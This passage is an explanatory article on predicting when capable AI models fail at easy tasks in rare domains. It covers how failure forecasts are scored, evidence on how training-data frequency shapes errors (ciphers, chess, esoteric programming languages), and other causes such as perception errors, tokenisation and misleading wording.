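# Predicting when a capable AI model will fail at easy tasks in rare domains

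## The prediction problem and how forecasts are scored

Failure prediction means estimating how likely an AI model is to get a given request wrong. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do some very hard tasks well and some very simple ones badly, and users often can't quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

GPT-6.2 Astra, a model from OpenAI, is a current example. In November 2026 Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, solved with two colleagues a problem that had stood open for decades: how to find the cheapest set of links joining every point of a network, using no random choices and an amount of work that grows only in proportion to the network's size. The three credit the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).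 Yet the same model gave wrong answers on about 2% of its attempts at the elementary prompts that Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, put to 18 models. One prompt in that set shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Models from several companies fail it. (The set contains only prompts that had already tripped at least one earlier model, so the error rate in ordinary use may well be lower.)

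A warning that the model may fail would be most useful when the user can't check the answer herself. Anyone who can see a picture of mugs can catch a miscount, but someone who asks for a short script in a programming language she has never used can't catch a mistake in it.

### The jagged profile

A model has a jagged capability profile when it does some hard tasks well but fails some easy ones. O'Toole (2026) traced the wording in *Phrase*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. On 18 September 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and seven co-authors posted a paper, based on an experiment with consultants, that described a "jagged technological frontier". On 25 July 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote of "jagged intelligence", giving the example of a model that could not tell whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Mollick replied with a link to the paper, and Karpathy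 said he might have seen it before.

The term has since spread beyond specialists. A New York Times story of April 2026, which The Irish Times also ran as *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026), described AI as far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. By November the phrase had appeared in the title of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on the company's own coding agents. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools such as a file editor, a code interpreter or web search. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model.

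The two original phrases describe slightly different things. Dell'Acqua and his co-authors meant that a model can succeed at some tasks and fail at others that look equally hard. If that is common, a model's record on one task is weak evidence about another that seems just as hard. Karpathy was describing an inversion, in which a model performs impressive feats but also makes silly mistakes. In that case, the user's own sense of difficulty is misleading.

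### What counts as easy, and what counts as rare

People call a task "easy" in at least three senses, and a task that is easy in one sense is often hard in another. It can be easy for people, like recognising a friend in a photograph, which nobody has written a few lines of code to do. It can require only a short algorithm, like multiplying two twelve-digit numbers, which hardly anyone can do in their head. Or it can be a task that models usually solve, which is measured by testing and changes with each new release. Tasks that are easier for people can even be harder for models. Across the kinds of task that Kelly and colleagues tested, people's accuracy and models' accuracy had a correlation of −0.64.

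The human sense of "easy" is the useful one for predicting failure, because people decide what to hand over to a model by their own idea of what is simple. An easy task is therefore one that most people, or most people who know the domain, do without difficulty. Much specialist work is easy by this definition. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks, which a working biologist meets every week but most other people would not know how to start.

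A rare domain here is a subject, language or format with few examples in the model's training data, because that is the kind of scarcity that could cause a failure. A domain can also be rare in the sense that few users ask about it, which leaves developers with few recorded successes and failures from which to learn how often the model goes wrong. One kind of rarity can occur without the other. A software library released last month may draw thousands of questions a day although the model's training data ends too early to include it, while millions of old patents are online and few people ask about them.

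### How training produces a model

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The developer feeds the model a passage with the next word missing, the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and a separate program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives an example in her essay *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026). After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", a word like "deserved" should end up with a high probability and "grapes" with a very low one. The same procedure can teach a model things that hardly look like language. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) trains a small model on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order.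 Each solved puzzle is written as a sentence with sixteen symbols for the starting board, one more for each tile moved, and a full stop. Predicting the next symbol then means predicting the next move. Nobody gives the model the rules, so anything it learns about them has to come from the examples. When a domain has few examples, the program makes few adjustments to the model based on that domain.

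Post-training covers everything the developer does afterwards to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on sample conversations and on instructions with good responses. They also pay people to pick the best of several replies, and use those choices for further training. This stage shapes the model's manner as well as its skill, making it fluent, friendly and willing in every subject, including those in which it has had little practice. Tone is therefore a poor warning sign, since a chatbot can, as Mitchell points out, summarise a book that does not exist as confidently as one that does.

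Post-training usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and an update makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The human choices just described can supply the scores, but automatic graders cost much less. They can compare a solution to a mathematics problem with the known answer, run a program through a set of tests, or check a proof. Developers can run enormous numbers of attempts where such graders exist. Many small domains have no automatic grader, so the model gets less of this practice in them, which would help explain why it can prove theorems and still get a simple question about an obscure file format wrong.

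### What a failure forecast is

A failure forecast is an estimated probability p = f(m, x) that a model m will get a request x wrong. The forecaster f can be a person, a fixed rule, the model itself, or an assessor, which is a separate predictor trained on records of a model's past successes and failures.

The definition leaves some choices open. "The model" has to include its set-up. A bare model, which answers from its prompt without a persistent workspace or tools, may miscount the entries in a long list that the same model counts correctly when it can run code. "Wrong" requires a grader and a standard for deciding, for example, whether a script that works but prints an extra blank line has failed. Models also normally choose each word partly at random, so the same request can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If a model fails a request on three attempts in ten, the best possible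 forecast is a 30% chance of failure, and even a perfect forecaster cannot say which attempts will fail.

A forecaster usually has more information the later the forecast is made. Before the model answers, the forecaster has only the request and what is already known about the model and the domain, such as how often the domain appears in training data or what the task seems to require. A warning at this stage can still send the request to a better tool or a human expert. While the model is answering, a developer can read the probabilities it assigns to each word, or the activity inside the network, and stop a reply that is going badly. Most ordinary users lack that access. Once the answer exists, a forecaster can ask the model how sure it is, draw several more answers to see whether they agree, or search for a source that settles the question. A checker that redoes the whole task correctly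 has solved the task rather than forecast whether the model would fail. Forecasters should be compared only when they have the same information, because someone who has read the answer should do better than someone who has seen only the question.

### Scoring ten forecasts

Suppose a forecaster rates ten requests, and a grader then marks the model's ten answers. The numbers are invented.

| Request | Forecast probability of error | Graded answer |
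|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | right |
| B | 15% | right |
| C | 20% | right |
| D | 25% | wrong |
| E | 30% | right |
| F | 70% | right |
| G | 75% | wrong |
| H | 80% | right |
| I | 85% | wrong |
| J | 90% | wrong |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the forecasts rank the requests. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher forecast probability of error than a randomly chosen success. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pairing each of the six successes with each of the four failures gives 24 pairs. Failures I and J have higher forecasts than all six successes, so those 12 pairs are in the correct order. G has a higher forecast than every success except H, which adds 5 pairs, and D has a higher forecast than only A, B and C, which adds 3. The forecaster has ordered 20 of the 24 pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 20/24,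 or about 0.83.

Calibration is a separate measure of how closely stated probabilities match observed rates. Answers given 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. A single answer can't show this, so the usual method is to sort the answers into groups. The forecasts for A to E average a 20% chance of error, which matches the one answer in five that was wrong. The forecasts for F to J average 80%, but only three in five were wrong, so the forecaster overestimated that group's error rate by 20 percentage points.

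Expected calibration error, or ECE, averages those gaps and weights each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Confidence is one minus the forecast probability of error, and accuracy is one minus the error rate, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is the same size as the gap between the forecast probability of error and the error rate. With two groups of five, ECE is ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.20 = 0.10.

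If the forecaster subtracts 20 points from each of the last five forecasts, ECE falls to zero, but AUROC stays at 0.83 because the order does not change. An adjustment that preserves the order can often fix poor calibration, given enough past outcomes to show how far off the forecasts were, but it cannot fix poor ranking. Rare domains may have too few past outcomes to work out such a correction, and one based on common requests may not suit unusual ones.

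ECE also depends on how the forecasts are grouped. Putting each of the ten original forecasts in its own group raises ECE from 0.10 to 0.35, even though the forecasts are the same. The original groups are also so small that a single answer can change the result substantially. If J had been correct, the gap in the upper group would have doubled to 40 points.

### Why an average cannot pick out the failures

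Developers usually describe a model's ability by its average score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with known answers. If the ten requests above are the benchmark, the model's score is 60%, and a forecaster who knows only that score has to give every request the same 40% probability of error. All 24 pairs are then ties, and each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 12/24 = 0.5. Identical forecasts always tie, so the AUROC would still be 0.5 if the benchmark had ten thousand items or the model got 98% of them right.

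The forecaster gave every answer a 40% chance of being wrong, and 40% of the answers were wrong, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. A forecast can therefore have a low ECE and still be useless for deciding which answer to check.

The obvious remedy is to compute a separate average for each category. If a model fails 5% of arithmetic questions and 40% of questions about charts, forecasts based on those two rates will beat 0.5 over the whole set, although all questions within a category still get the same forecast. Finer categories should do better, until each has too few test items to estimate a rate. Rare domains reach that point first, and many have no benchmark at all. The forecaster must then rely on the model's results in a similar domain, which may not carry over.

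### Mitchell's challenge

Mitchell writes in The Yale Review that for humans, "one kind of skill can often predict abilities at similar skills", but she denies that this is so for AI. A person who can do long division can almost certainly add, and examiners rely on that kind of regularity when they infer a great deal from a short test. If models lack it, we can infer little from a model's test score beyond its performance on the items tested.

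Her main evidence is that small changes to a problem can make a model fail. In one word problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The altered version adds that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit small, which doesn't change the answer of 190. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse on problems altered like this. Mitchell also describes good scores that depend on something other than the skill being tested, which makes them poor predictors of how a model will do on the next case. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, did very well on programming questions published before its training data ended and much worse on later ones, a strong sign that it had seen the earlier questions. An image classifier described in 2018 was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler.

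These examples concern older systems, and they support a weaker claim than the one Mitchell makes. Lower accuracy on altered problems shows that skill carries over imperfectly, but a model that solved the original may still be likelier than another to solve the altered version. Her claim is testable, because if it is strictly true, a forecaster who knows only how a model did on neighbouring tasks should have an AUROC close to 0.5. Evidence from current models is mixed. Kelly and colleagues found that failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing close variants of it, which favours Mitchell. But they also found that different models tended to fail on the same variant, so something about the request itself must make failure more likely.

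Mitchell's essay also casts doubt on a second source of forecasts, the model's own confidence. She writes that models lack a sense of when to be confident and when to be unsure, and that they struggle with tasks that differ sufficiently from their training data. If the latter is true, forecasters could use distance from the training data to predict failure, even where skill on neighbouring tasks doesn't predict performance.

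## Why models fail at easy tasks, and which failures come from scarce data

A model can fail at an easy task for several reasons, and scarce training data is only one of them. A forecaster who blames every such failure on scarce data will miss the ones with other causes, so it helps to look first at what current models get wrong.

### What current models get wrong

Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind and other parts of Google published *Humanity's First Exam* in November 2026. It has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with a seed prompt and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill. Eighteen models answered every prompt six times, without tools.

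The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. A stricter score measures the chance that a model gets all four prompts in a family right on four attempts each, for sixteen correct answers in total. The top five averaged 85.8% on this score, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Occasional errors lower it sharply. If a model gets a prompt right on five of its six attempts, only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four attempts contain no error, so that prompt's score falls to a third.

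GPT-6.2 Astra completes 92% of families without an error. If each of its attempts had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, it would complete only about 70%. The difference arises because its errors are concentrated on a few prompts that it gets wrong nearly every time. Allowing it four attempts instead of one raises its success rate only from 97.8% to 97.9%. Repeated failures like these should be easier to forecast than random ones. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the stricter score comes from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts, and about half from prompts that it sometimes got right.

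These percentages don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because every prompt in the set had already caused at least one test model to fail. Each seed also had to be solved by at least three of four people. People working with pen and paper got 90.8% of the final seeds right, which is lower than the best models' single-attempt scores.

Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the prompts include an image. The two most common mistakes are misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Claude Fable 5.2, one of the tested models, assigned these causes. Gemini 4 Carbon, also tested, assigned the same cause in 84% of cases.

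Kelly and colleagues do not list rarity in the training data among the causes, because they did not set out to measure it. They give no corpus counts (the number of training documents that mention a given thing), and much of their material is ordinary, such as coffee mugs and bunches of keys. The exam therefore cannot show what share of easy failures comes from scarce data, but it does show that models can fail on subjects that are not obviously rare.

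In September 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues published *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* in *Nature*. They tested successive models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families and found that the models made errors even on the tasks people judged easiest. The later models also tended to give wrong answers where earlier ones had avoided answering.

Accuracy on easy text tasks has since become very high. The 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam* averaged 98% on its mathematical and algorithmic seeds, even though the authors had chosen those prompts to cause trouble. When models were wrong, they still seldom declined to give a definite answer (4% of cases). Zhou and colleagues found that models did better on tasks that people consider easier, whereas Kelly and colleagues found that seeds solved by all four people were no easier for models than seeds solved by three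 (89% against 93%). But the newer exam includes only easy prompts that a model had already got wrong, which could hide the pattern that Zhou and colleagues found.

### How next-word training favours the common

The argument that scarce data causes failures starts from the fact that models spend most of their training predicting the next word of internet text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that this training would affect how models perform every other task. ("Autoregression" means predicting each item in a sequence from the items before it.) They predicted that models would do better on tasks that are common in the training text, better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, and, to a lesser degree, better when the question is. They expected this even for tasks with a fixed procedure and a single right answer, where probability should not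 matter.

The paper's main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 turns "emit" into "rzvg", and a shift of 12 turns it into "qyuf". A person who can undo one can undo the other. But people on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle hints, and there is no similar custom for 12. By the paper's estimate, 13 is more than 100 times as common as 12 in internet text. A model therefore gets far less practice with 12 and learns its letter substitutions less well.

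Bayes' rule shows how that weaker knowledge becomes a wrong answer:

P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) ÷ P(input)

Here the input is the coded word and the output is a candidate for the original. P(input) is the same for every candidate, so only the other two terms affect the ranking. P(input | output) is the probability of seeing this coded word if the candidate is the original, and P(output) is how common the candidate is. Someone who knew the cipher perfectly would give the right word a P(input | output) of 1 and every other word 0, so how common the words were would not matter. A neural network rarely gives anything a probability of exactly zero, so common words keep some advantage. This advantage matters more when the network's estimates of P(input | output) favor the right word less strongly.

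Suppose the hidden word is "emit" and the only other candidate is "exit", which differs by one letter and is, say, twenty times as common. All the numbers below are invented.

| Shift | Candidate | P(input given candidate) | Relative commonness | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | emit | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 98% |
| 13 | exit | 0.001 | 20 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 12 | emit | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 33% |
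| 12 | exit | 0.06 | 20 | 1.20 | 67% |

With the familiar shift, the model answers "emit". With the unfamiliar one, it still assigns the coded word ten times the probability under "emit" as under "exit", but "exit" is so much more common that the model answers "exit". The rule describes the problem a network is trained to solve, and any system that solves that problem approximately should make this kind of error. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that a network literally computes these two terms.

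For example, when given the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 replied "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet," which is fluent English but wrong from the first word.

The authors tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on common and rare versions of several tasks. These are GPT-4's results:

| Common version | Rarer version | Accuracy, common | Accuracy, rarer |
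|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 1 | Decode a shift of 2 | 82% | 2% |
| Join the first letters of words | Join the second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | Sort words in reverse | 80% | 32% |

(The first calculation in the third row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit.) The sorting task also included sorting numbers as a control. In C4, a large public collection of web text, "alphabetical order" appears about 150 times as often as "reverse alphabetical order", but "ascending order" and "descending order" appear about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both orders, with accuracies of 82% and 80%. So sorting backwards is not hard in itself, at least for numbers.

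Frequency did not fully explain GPT-4's performance on shift ciphers. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3. The paper suggests that GPT-4's training data may differ from C4, or that the type of document may matter. Shifts of 13 appear mostly in forum posts, while shifts of 1 and 3 appear mostly in texts that explain how ciphers work. Either way, a forecaster who uses a public dataset as a stand-in for private training data can be wrong about which tasks a model will do better on.

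A model can also fail at a common task when the correct answer is unusual. GPT-4 decoded the familiar shift of 13 with 51% accuracy when the hidden sentence was ordinary English, but with only 13% accuracy when it was a jumble of words. This effect is harder to use in a forecast made before the model answers, because the forecaster usually doesn't know the correct answer. She may still know what type of answer to expect. For example, someone who asks a model to decode a list of serial numbers can expect that the answer won't look like ordinary text.

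### What scarcity does inside the network

McCoy and colleagues tested models that were already trained, so they could not measure the effect of changing the training data. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They trained versions of OLMo, an open language model, with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and inserted entirely new tasks into the training text at chosen frequencies. Only the larger versions learned the tasks that were both infrequent and complex.

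To explain this, the authors analysed a simpler network that learns many tasks at once and has room for a limited number of features, the patterns it uses to produce answers. They proved that the best such network keeps the features with the highest utility:

u = π × λ

π is the share of training examples that come from the task, and λ is how much the feature reduces error on it. Suppose task A makes up 90% of the data and task B makes up 10%, and each has three features worth 10, 4 and 1. A's features have utilities of 9, 3.6 and 0.9, while B's have 1, 0.4 and 0.1. A network with room for two features spends both on A and learns nothing about B. With room for three, it takes B's best feature, because 1 is more than 0.9. A rare task therefore competes with the finer details of common ones, and it can lose even when the network would be perfectly able to learn it alone.

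Small networks can also forget a rare task between examples. Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for 1,280 training steps at a time and then reintroduced it. Small networks learned something each time the task returned, but further training on common tasks overwrote it. Larger networks had already learned the common tasks well, so those tasks caused only weak updates, and the networks retained what they had learned about the rare task until they next saw it.

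So the number of examples needed varies by model. Companies sell the same generation of model in several sizes, and a domain with enough examples for the largest may have too few for the smallest. The number also depends on the complexity of the task, so a rare but very simple format may cause no trouble. However, the OLMo versions in this study were small, and the results don't establish the threshold for a leading commercial model.

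Easy examples can also be scarce in the training data. Bhatia trained a small model on a million solved 15-puzzles, all from random starting boards, and it solved 99.9% of new random boards. When he gave it a board that was one move from finished, it made a few moves and then lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already solved. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million starting boards probably included none. The model had seen hardly any of the nearly finished boards that people learn first.

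This limits how well frequency can predict failures. The model was trained entirely on the 15 puzzle, so a count of how often the subject appeared would have suggested that the model was unlikely to fail at it. To predict the failure, a forecaster would have had to guess that a board's distance from the solution mattered, and then count boards by that distance.

### Evidence from newer models

GPT-4 is long out of date, and models now normally work through a problem in writing before they answer. In September 2024, McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of their tests on OpenAI's o1, an early model of this kind (*When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, 2024). Output probability still affected o1's performance on the cipher, with accuracy rising from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

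The effect of task frequency had shrunk, and o1 did about equally well on the original pairs of common and rare tasks. The difference came back on harder tasks, such as sorting words that all began with "i", which forces a comparison of later letters. o1 also used more text to reason through the rare versions of some tasks. Its accuracy was 99.9% when joining second letters and 100% when joining first letters, but joining second letters took far more steps. Reasoning seems to let a model make up for weak knowledge with extra work, until the task becomes too hard for that to be enough.

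Tests on models from 2025 and 2026 point the same way, although few of them used ciphers. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used chess because the rules are the same in every position, while some positions are far more familiar than others. They built three sets of 500 positions. The first contained positions that had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For the second, they played ten random moves for each side and discarded any position found in the database. For the third, they scattered pieces at random on the board, subject to a few rules that kept the position valid. They asked each model for the strongest move and recorded how often the reply was illegal:

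| Model | Familiar | After random moves | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

At its minimal reasoning setting, GPT-5 also gave illegal moves in at least 70% of the scattered positions. More reasoning reduced its illegal moves and improved its play in all three sets. But even with moderate reasoning, its moves lost an average of about three pawns' worth of advantage in the scattered positions, compared with about an eighth of a pawn in the familiar ones. It also wrote about five times as much text to choose a move in the scattered positions as in the familiar ones.

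These results fit the scarce-data account but do not rule out other explanations. Scattered positions also differ from familiar ones in which pieces are on the board and what threats they make, and Pleiss and colleagues had no human results on the scattered positions for comparison. Almost half of the Claude Opus 4.6 replies that they scored as illegal were ones their software could not read as moves, although the overall pattern held when they scored the moves in a second notation. They also ran Gemini and Claude at the lowest reasoning settings, and all three companies have since released stronger models.

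Models show a milder version of the effect with rare words. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests whether models can judge grammar when sentences contain rarer words. When six models had to answer yes or no about one set of passive sentences, their average accuracy fell from 91.4% with common words to 76.2% with the rarest. Under a second scoring method, accuracy dropped only slightly for some kinds of sentence and rose slightly for one. The paper attributes these results to rare words interacting with particular constructions, not simply to a loss of grammatical knowledge.

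Better instructions can partly make up for scarce training data. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) presents a method of generating instructions for a model, and on shift ciphers it helped most with the less common shifts. The remaining errors can be oddly specific. With a shift of 10, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, often misplaced "s" and "t" in the alphabet. Failures also occur in programming, where GPT-5.4 rarely produced runnable code in the scarcest of the deliberately obscure languages in *EsoLang-Bench* (2026).

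### Uneven practice in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can break the link between how often a task appears in text and how well a model does it. For example, a developer could write a program that generates ciphers with every shift from 1 to 25 and checks the model's answers. The model would then practice a shift of 12 as much as a shift of 13, even though 12 appears far less often in the text corpus. Outsiders usually can't see which tasks a laboratory has trained a model on this way, so they can't correct predictions based on text frequency.

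But the practice also leaves gaps, because it depends on automatic grading. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) identifies a shortage of reliable reward signals and suitable training data as the main obstacle to extending the method to more subjects. The researchers had to build their own collection covering mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables.

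A grader is also not enough if the model never succeeds, because training needs some attempts to score better than others. If a model solves a task 20% of the time, it has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. If it solves the task once in a thousand attempts, that chance is under 1%, and a grader that marks only right or wrong will usually give all eight attempts the same score. A model that learned little about a domain in pretraining may therefore gain little from practising it afterwards, unless the developer starts with easier exercises or gives credit for partial solutions.

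Practice in one area can improve a model's skill in another, but this too seems to favour familiar subjects. In the 2025 paper, two versions of Qwen2.5, an open model, were trained on each of the six areas. Mathematics, code and science, which appear often in pretraining, improved readily even when the practice came from a different area. If that holds generally, a rare domain both has fewer examples in the pretraining text and benefits less from practice elsewhere. But these models had only 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and training at the leading laboratories may now spread skills more widely.

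How easily answers in a domain can be checked can also help predict whether a model will fail there. A model may be less likely to fail at a rare puzzle with a simple automatic checker than the puzzle's frequency in the training corpus would suggest. A little-used legal form has neither plentiful training data nor an easy check, since only a specialist can judge whether it is correct.

### Causes other than scarce data

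Perception is the biggest of the other causes of failure in *Humanity's First Exam*, and more reasoning does little to fix it. When Gemini 4 Carbon moved from low to high reasoning effort, its score on the strict sixteen-attempt measure rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. A model that has misread a picture can reason carefully from the wrong facts. The kind of request predicts these failures better than how common the subject is in training data. Mugs are common, but nobody has counted how often training images show four mugs without steam, partly hidden by other mugs. About one failed case in six involved objects that were hidden, overlapping or drawn over, so a forecaster could flag requests to count or locate such objects, whatever the subject.

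Another possible cause is tokenisation, the step that cuts text into chunks before a model receives it. A chunk may be a whole word, so the model does not directly receive the letters inside it. This is a natural explanation for mistakes in spelling and letter-counting, but tokenisation alone can't account for the gap between common and rare ciphers, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can spell words that form a single chunk. When McCoy and colleagues tested them on 1,000 such words, both models got more than 99% right.

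Results on letter-counting also suggest that models can work around the problem of tokenisation. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked models to count one character in a short passage. OpenAI's o1 scored 100%, while GPT-4o scored 15% and DeepSeek's R1, also a reasoning model, scored 5%. All of these models are now old. Errors from tokenisation should depend more on whether a task involves individual letters than on its subject. They still overlap somewhat with rarity, because the usual tokenisation methods keep common words whole and split rare ones into several pieces.

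Some failures are slips in a procedure that the model knows. In *Humanity's First Exam*, models failed to carry out a simple text procedure in 132 cases, and in 42 of these the response worked out the right result but then gave a different final answer. Most of the 132 failures came from the smallest and fastest models. Longer tasks give models more chances to slip. With a 1% chance of error at each step, a model completes ten steps without error about 90% of the time, but a hundred steps only about 37% of the time. Malek and colleagues saw accuracy fall in this way when they made tasks longer without making any step harder. The number of steps predicts these failures better than the rarity of the subject does, although weak knowledge of a rare format would presumably raise the chance of error at each step.

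Misleading wording is the cause most closely tied to frequency, but it leads to more failures when the wording is common. Malek and colleagues collected 97 well-known puzzles and changed each one slightly so that the answer became obvious. In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? With those numbers they can't, and proving it takes some thought. The altered version starts with 15 purple chameleons, so each one can meet a yellow one and they all end up maroon.

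Models that did well on the famous puzzles tended to fail the trivial versions, often by repeating steps from the harder solution. Every model did better when the easy logic stayed the same but the setting changed, for example from chameleons to football fans. The models were therefore able to solve the problem, but the familiar wording had led them to the answer to the famous version. Current models also make this mistake, though less often than they make errors of perception. Kelly and colleagues attribute 8% of wrong answers to models solving the well-known version of a question or accepting a false premise instead of reading the detail that had changed.

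Under Bayes' rule, the famous answer has such a high P(output) that a small change in the input does not outweigh it. A forecaster who looked only for rare subjects would rate the altered chameleon puzzle as safe, because the original is common on the internet. To predict this failure, she would have to check whether the request closely resembles something much more common that has a different answer. A model makes the same kind of error when it reads "emit" as "exit".

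## Rare programming languages as a test of familiarity

Rare subjects are often harder too, so it is difficult to tell why a model fails at them. In the chess study, for example, the scattered positions were unfamiliar but also contained unusual threats. In programming, researchers can keep the problem the same and change only the language. Checking whether the brackets in a line of text balance takes the same reasoning in any language, and running the program shows whether it works. If a model solves the problem in Python, it evidently has a method, so if it then fails in a little-used language, the language must be the obstacle. The model may have seen few examples of that language, or the language may be awkward to write in, and the comparison alone can't show which.

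### Eighty problems in five obscure languages

*EsoLang-Bench*, which Aman Sharma and Paras Chopra first released in March 2026, uses five "esoteric" languages, whose inventors made them strange on purpose.

| Language | How a program works | Repositories | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands move along a row of memory cells and change their values | 2,028 | 6% |
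| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any meaning | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | Commands sit on a grid, and the program can run across it in four directions | 86 | 11% |
| Unlambda | Functions apply to other functions, and there are no variables | 25 | 1% |
| Shakespeare | The program is the script of a play, and the dialogue does the arithmetic | 11 | 3% |

The repositories are projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, whose owners had tagged them with the language's name by 4 May 2026. Python had 684,596 such projects. The best score is the highest across five models and five prompting methods.

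The 80 problems come in four tiers of 20. The easiest tier includes adding two integers and counting vowels. The hardest includes working out who is left when every third person in a circle drops out. A program passes only if it prints exactly the right output on all six tests. All five languages can express any algorithm that Python can. One of the two authors solved most of the problems in these languages using only the documentation and an interpreter to run the code.

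Every prompt included the language's documentation. The top models solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript. In the rare languages, scores ranged from 0% to 11%, and no model solved any problem above the easiest tier. The best score came from solving nine of the 20 problems in that tier.

Some of these scores may come from older models than the May version of the paper lists. That version names GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5, o4-mini and Qwen3-235B. An earlier version has GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 in place of the first three, but its results are identical for every language and prompting method.

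In *EsoLang-Bench*, adding three solved examples to the prompt raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Examples helped much more in *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025), which tested models on four other languages: Minipy, Pyth, Rhokell and 0815. A model first attempted some problems, people checked its solutions, and later prompts included the correct ones as examples. Accuracy rose from 17% to 31% on a set of Pyth problems and from 51% to 65% on a set of Minipy problems. *EsoLang-Bench* attributes the difference to how closely these four languages resemble Python, which would let a model reuse what it already knows. The 2025 study also picked examples similar to the new problem, while *EsoLang-Bench* used the same three every time. If resemblance is the main reason, a forecaster should consider how much a rare language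 differs from common ones, as well as how rare it is.

### From wrong answers to invalid programs

A program can fail in three ways. The interpreter can reject it before it runs (a compile error), it can crash or never finish (a runtime error), or it can finish and print the wrong thing (a logic error).

In the earlier version of *EsoLang-Bench*, the interpreter rejected 12% to 20% of the models' Brainfuck programs, while 55% to 65% ran and gave wrong output. It rejected 88% to 95% of their Unlambda programs and all of their Whitespace programs. The paper's explanation is that a model with some exposure to a language learns its syntax but still makes mistakes about what the program does, while a model with almost no exposure can't write a valid program.

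Befunge-98 and Shakespeare don't fit this account well. The project page for *EsoLang-Bench* classes 93% of Befunge-98 errors as runtime errors, because programs looped endlessly around the grid, and 59% of Shakespeare errors as runtime errors. Shakespeare has the fewest repositories of the five languages, so its programs should have been among the most likely to be rejected. But its statements are stylised English, and models have seen a great deal of English.

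Whitespace poses an extra problem because a model has to reply entirely in invisible characters. The earlier version of the paper suggested that software between the model and the interpreter might remove or alter the spaces. The May version rejects this, reporting that current tokenisers can reproduce a working program exactly and that models added visible text, such as an English introduction, even when told not to. According to the appendix, the three solved examples were problems from the benchmark itself, so a model could have scored 3 out of 80 by copying them. Every model still scored zero in Whitespace, which suggests that the models had trouble producing the invisible text, however well they knew the language.

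### Repository counts do not rank the five languages

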